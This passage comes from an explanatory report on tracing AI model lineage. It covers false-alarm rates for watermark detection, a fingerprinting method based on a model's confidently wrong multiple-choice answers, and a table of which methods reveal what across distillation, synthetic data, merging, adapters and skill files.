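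Real texts are not fully independent. If an unmarked model happens to use green-list words often, all its texts are more likely to cause false alarms. A model's settings can also matter. When te Lintelo and colleagues made unmarked models always choose the most likely next token, false alarms rose to as much as 5.5%. At that rate, the three-in-five rule would produce about 1.5 false alarms among the 980 sources, still far fewer than the 54 from testing single texts. An investigator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on text from unmarked models run the same way as the suspect model.

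### Fingerprints from a model's answers

A buyer often cannot inspect a vendor's weights but can question the vendor's agent. Stemma, a method from Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), works under these conditions. It is separate from Krishna and Jain's *STEMMA*.

In this method, the investigator first gives a possible ancestor 3,000 multiple-choice questions and looks for those it answers wrongly, but confidently and consistently. Right answers are of little use because any good model may give them. The investigator also drops questions on which an unrelated model often makes the same mistake, and keeps the best 40. The suspected descendant then answers each question four times, with the options in a different order each time. Its score is the share of its 160 answers that match the ancestor's.

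In one comparison, selected questions distinguished a related model from an unrelated one better than random questions did. On 40 random questions, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B agreed with its base model on 32, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B agreed with that base on 21. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin tested the method on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. It scored a related pair higher than an unrelated one 96.7% of the time. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of unrelated pairs, it found 87.8% of the related ones. If an investigator compared one suspect with 1,000 possible ancestors, only one of them real, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about ten false matches and at most one true one.

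A match points to the model that supplied the weights, not to the teacher. The researchers group a distilled student with its own base, so a Mistral model trained on another company's answers still belongs to the Mistral group. The buyer could learn which open model a vendor started from, and perhaps look up that model's evaluations, but not which models the vendor used as teachers.

### Which method suits which route?

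All these results are statistical, and a wrong accusation can do harm. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool therefore reports only that a model's weights are consistent with descent from another model. Heavy further training can weaken a fingerprint even when nobody means to hide anything. Researchers have also defeated fingerprints that others believed robust, so a negative result does not rule out descent when a developer has a reason to conceal a model's origin.

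The table shows what each method could reveal about each route. Some entries are inferences from how a method works. For example, none of these studies tested skill files, but a long enough file could contain identifiable traces of its author.

| Route | Weight fingerprint | Merge decomposition | Reference-based detection | Marks in outputs | Behavioural fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Student's base, not the teacher | Nothing | Teacher, if it is on the list | Teacher, if marked | Student's base, not the teacher |
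| Synthetic data | Student's base, not the data's author | Nothing | Uncertain with several authors or rewritten text | Author, if enough of the text carries its mark | Student's base, not the data's author |
| Merging | Shared base | Parents and their shares, if all are on the list | Not designed for this | Not tested | Shared base |
| Adapters | Base, once someone folds the adapter in | The adapter's share, if it is on the list | Teacher behind the adapter's training data, if on the list | That teacher, if marked | Base of the combined model |
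| Skill files | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Author, if marked and the file is long enough | Nothing |
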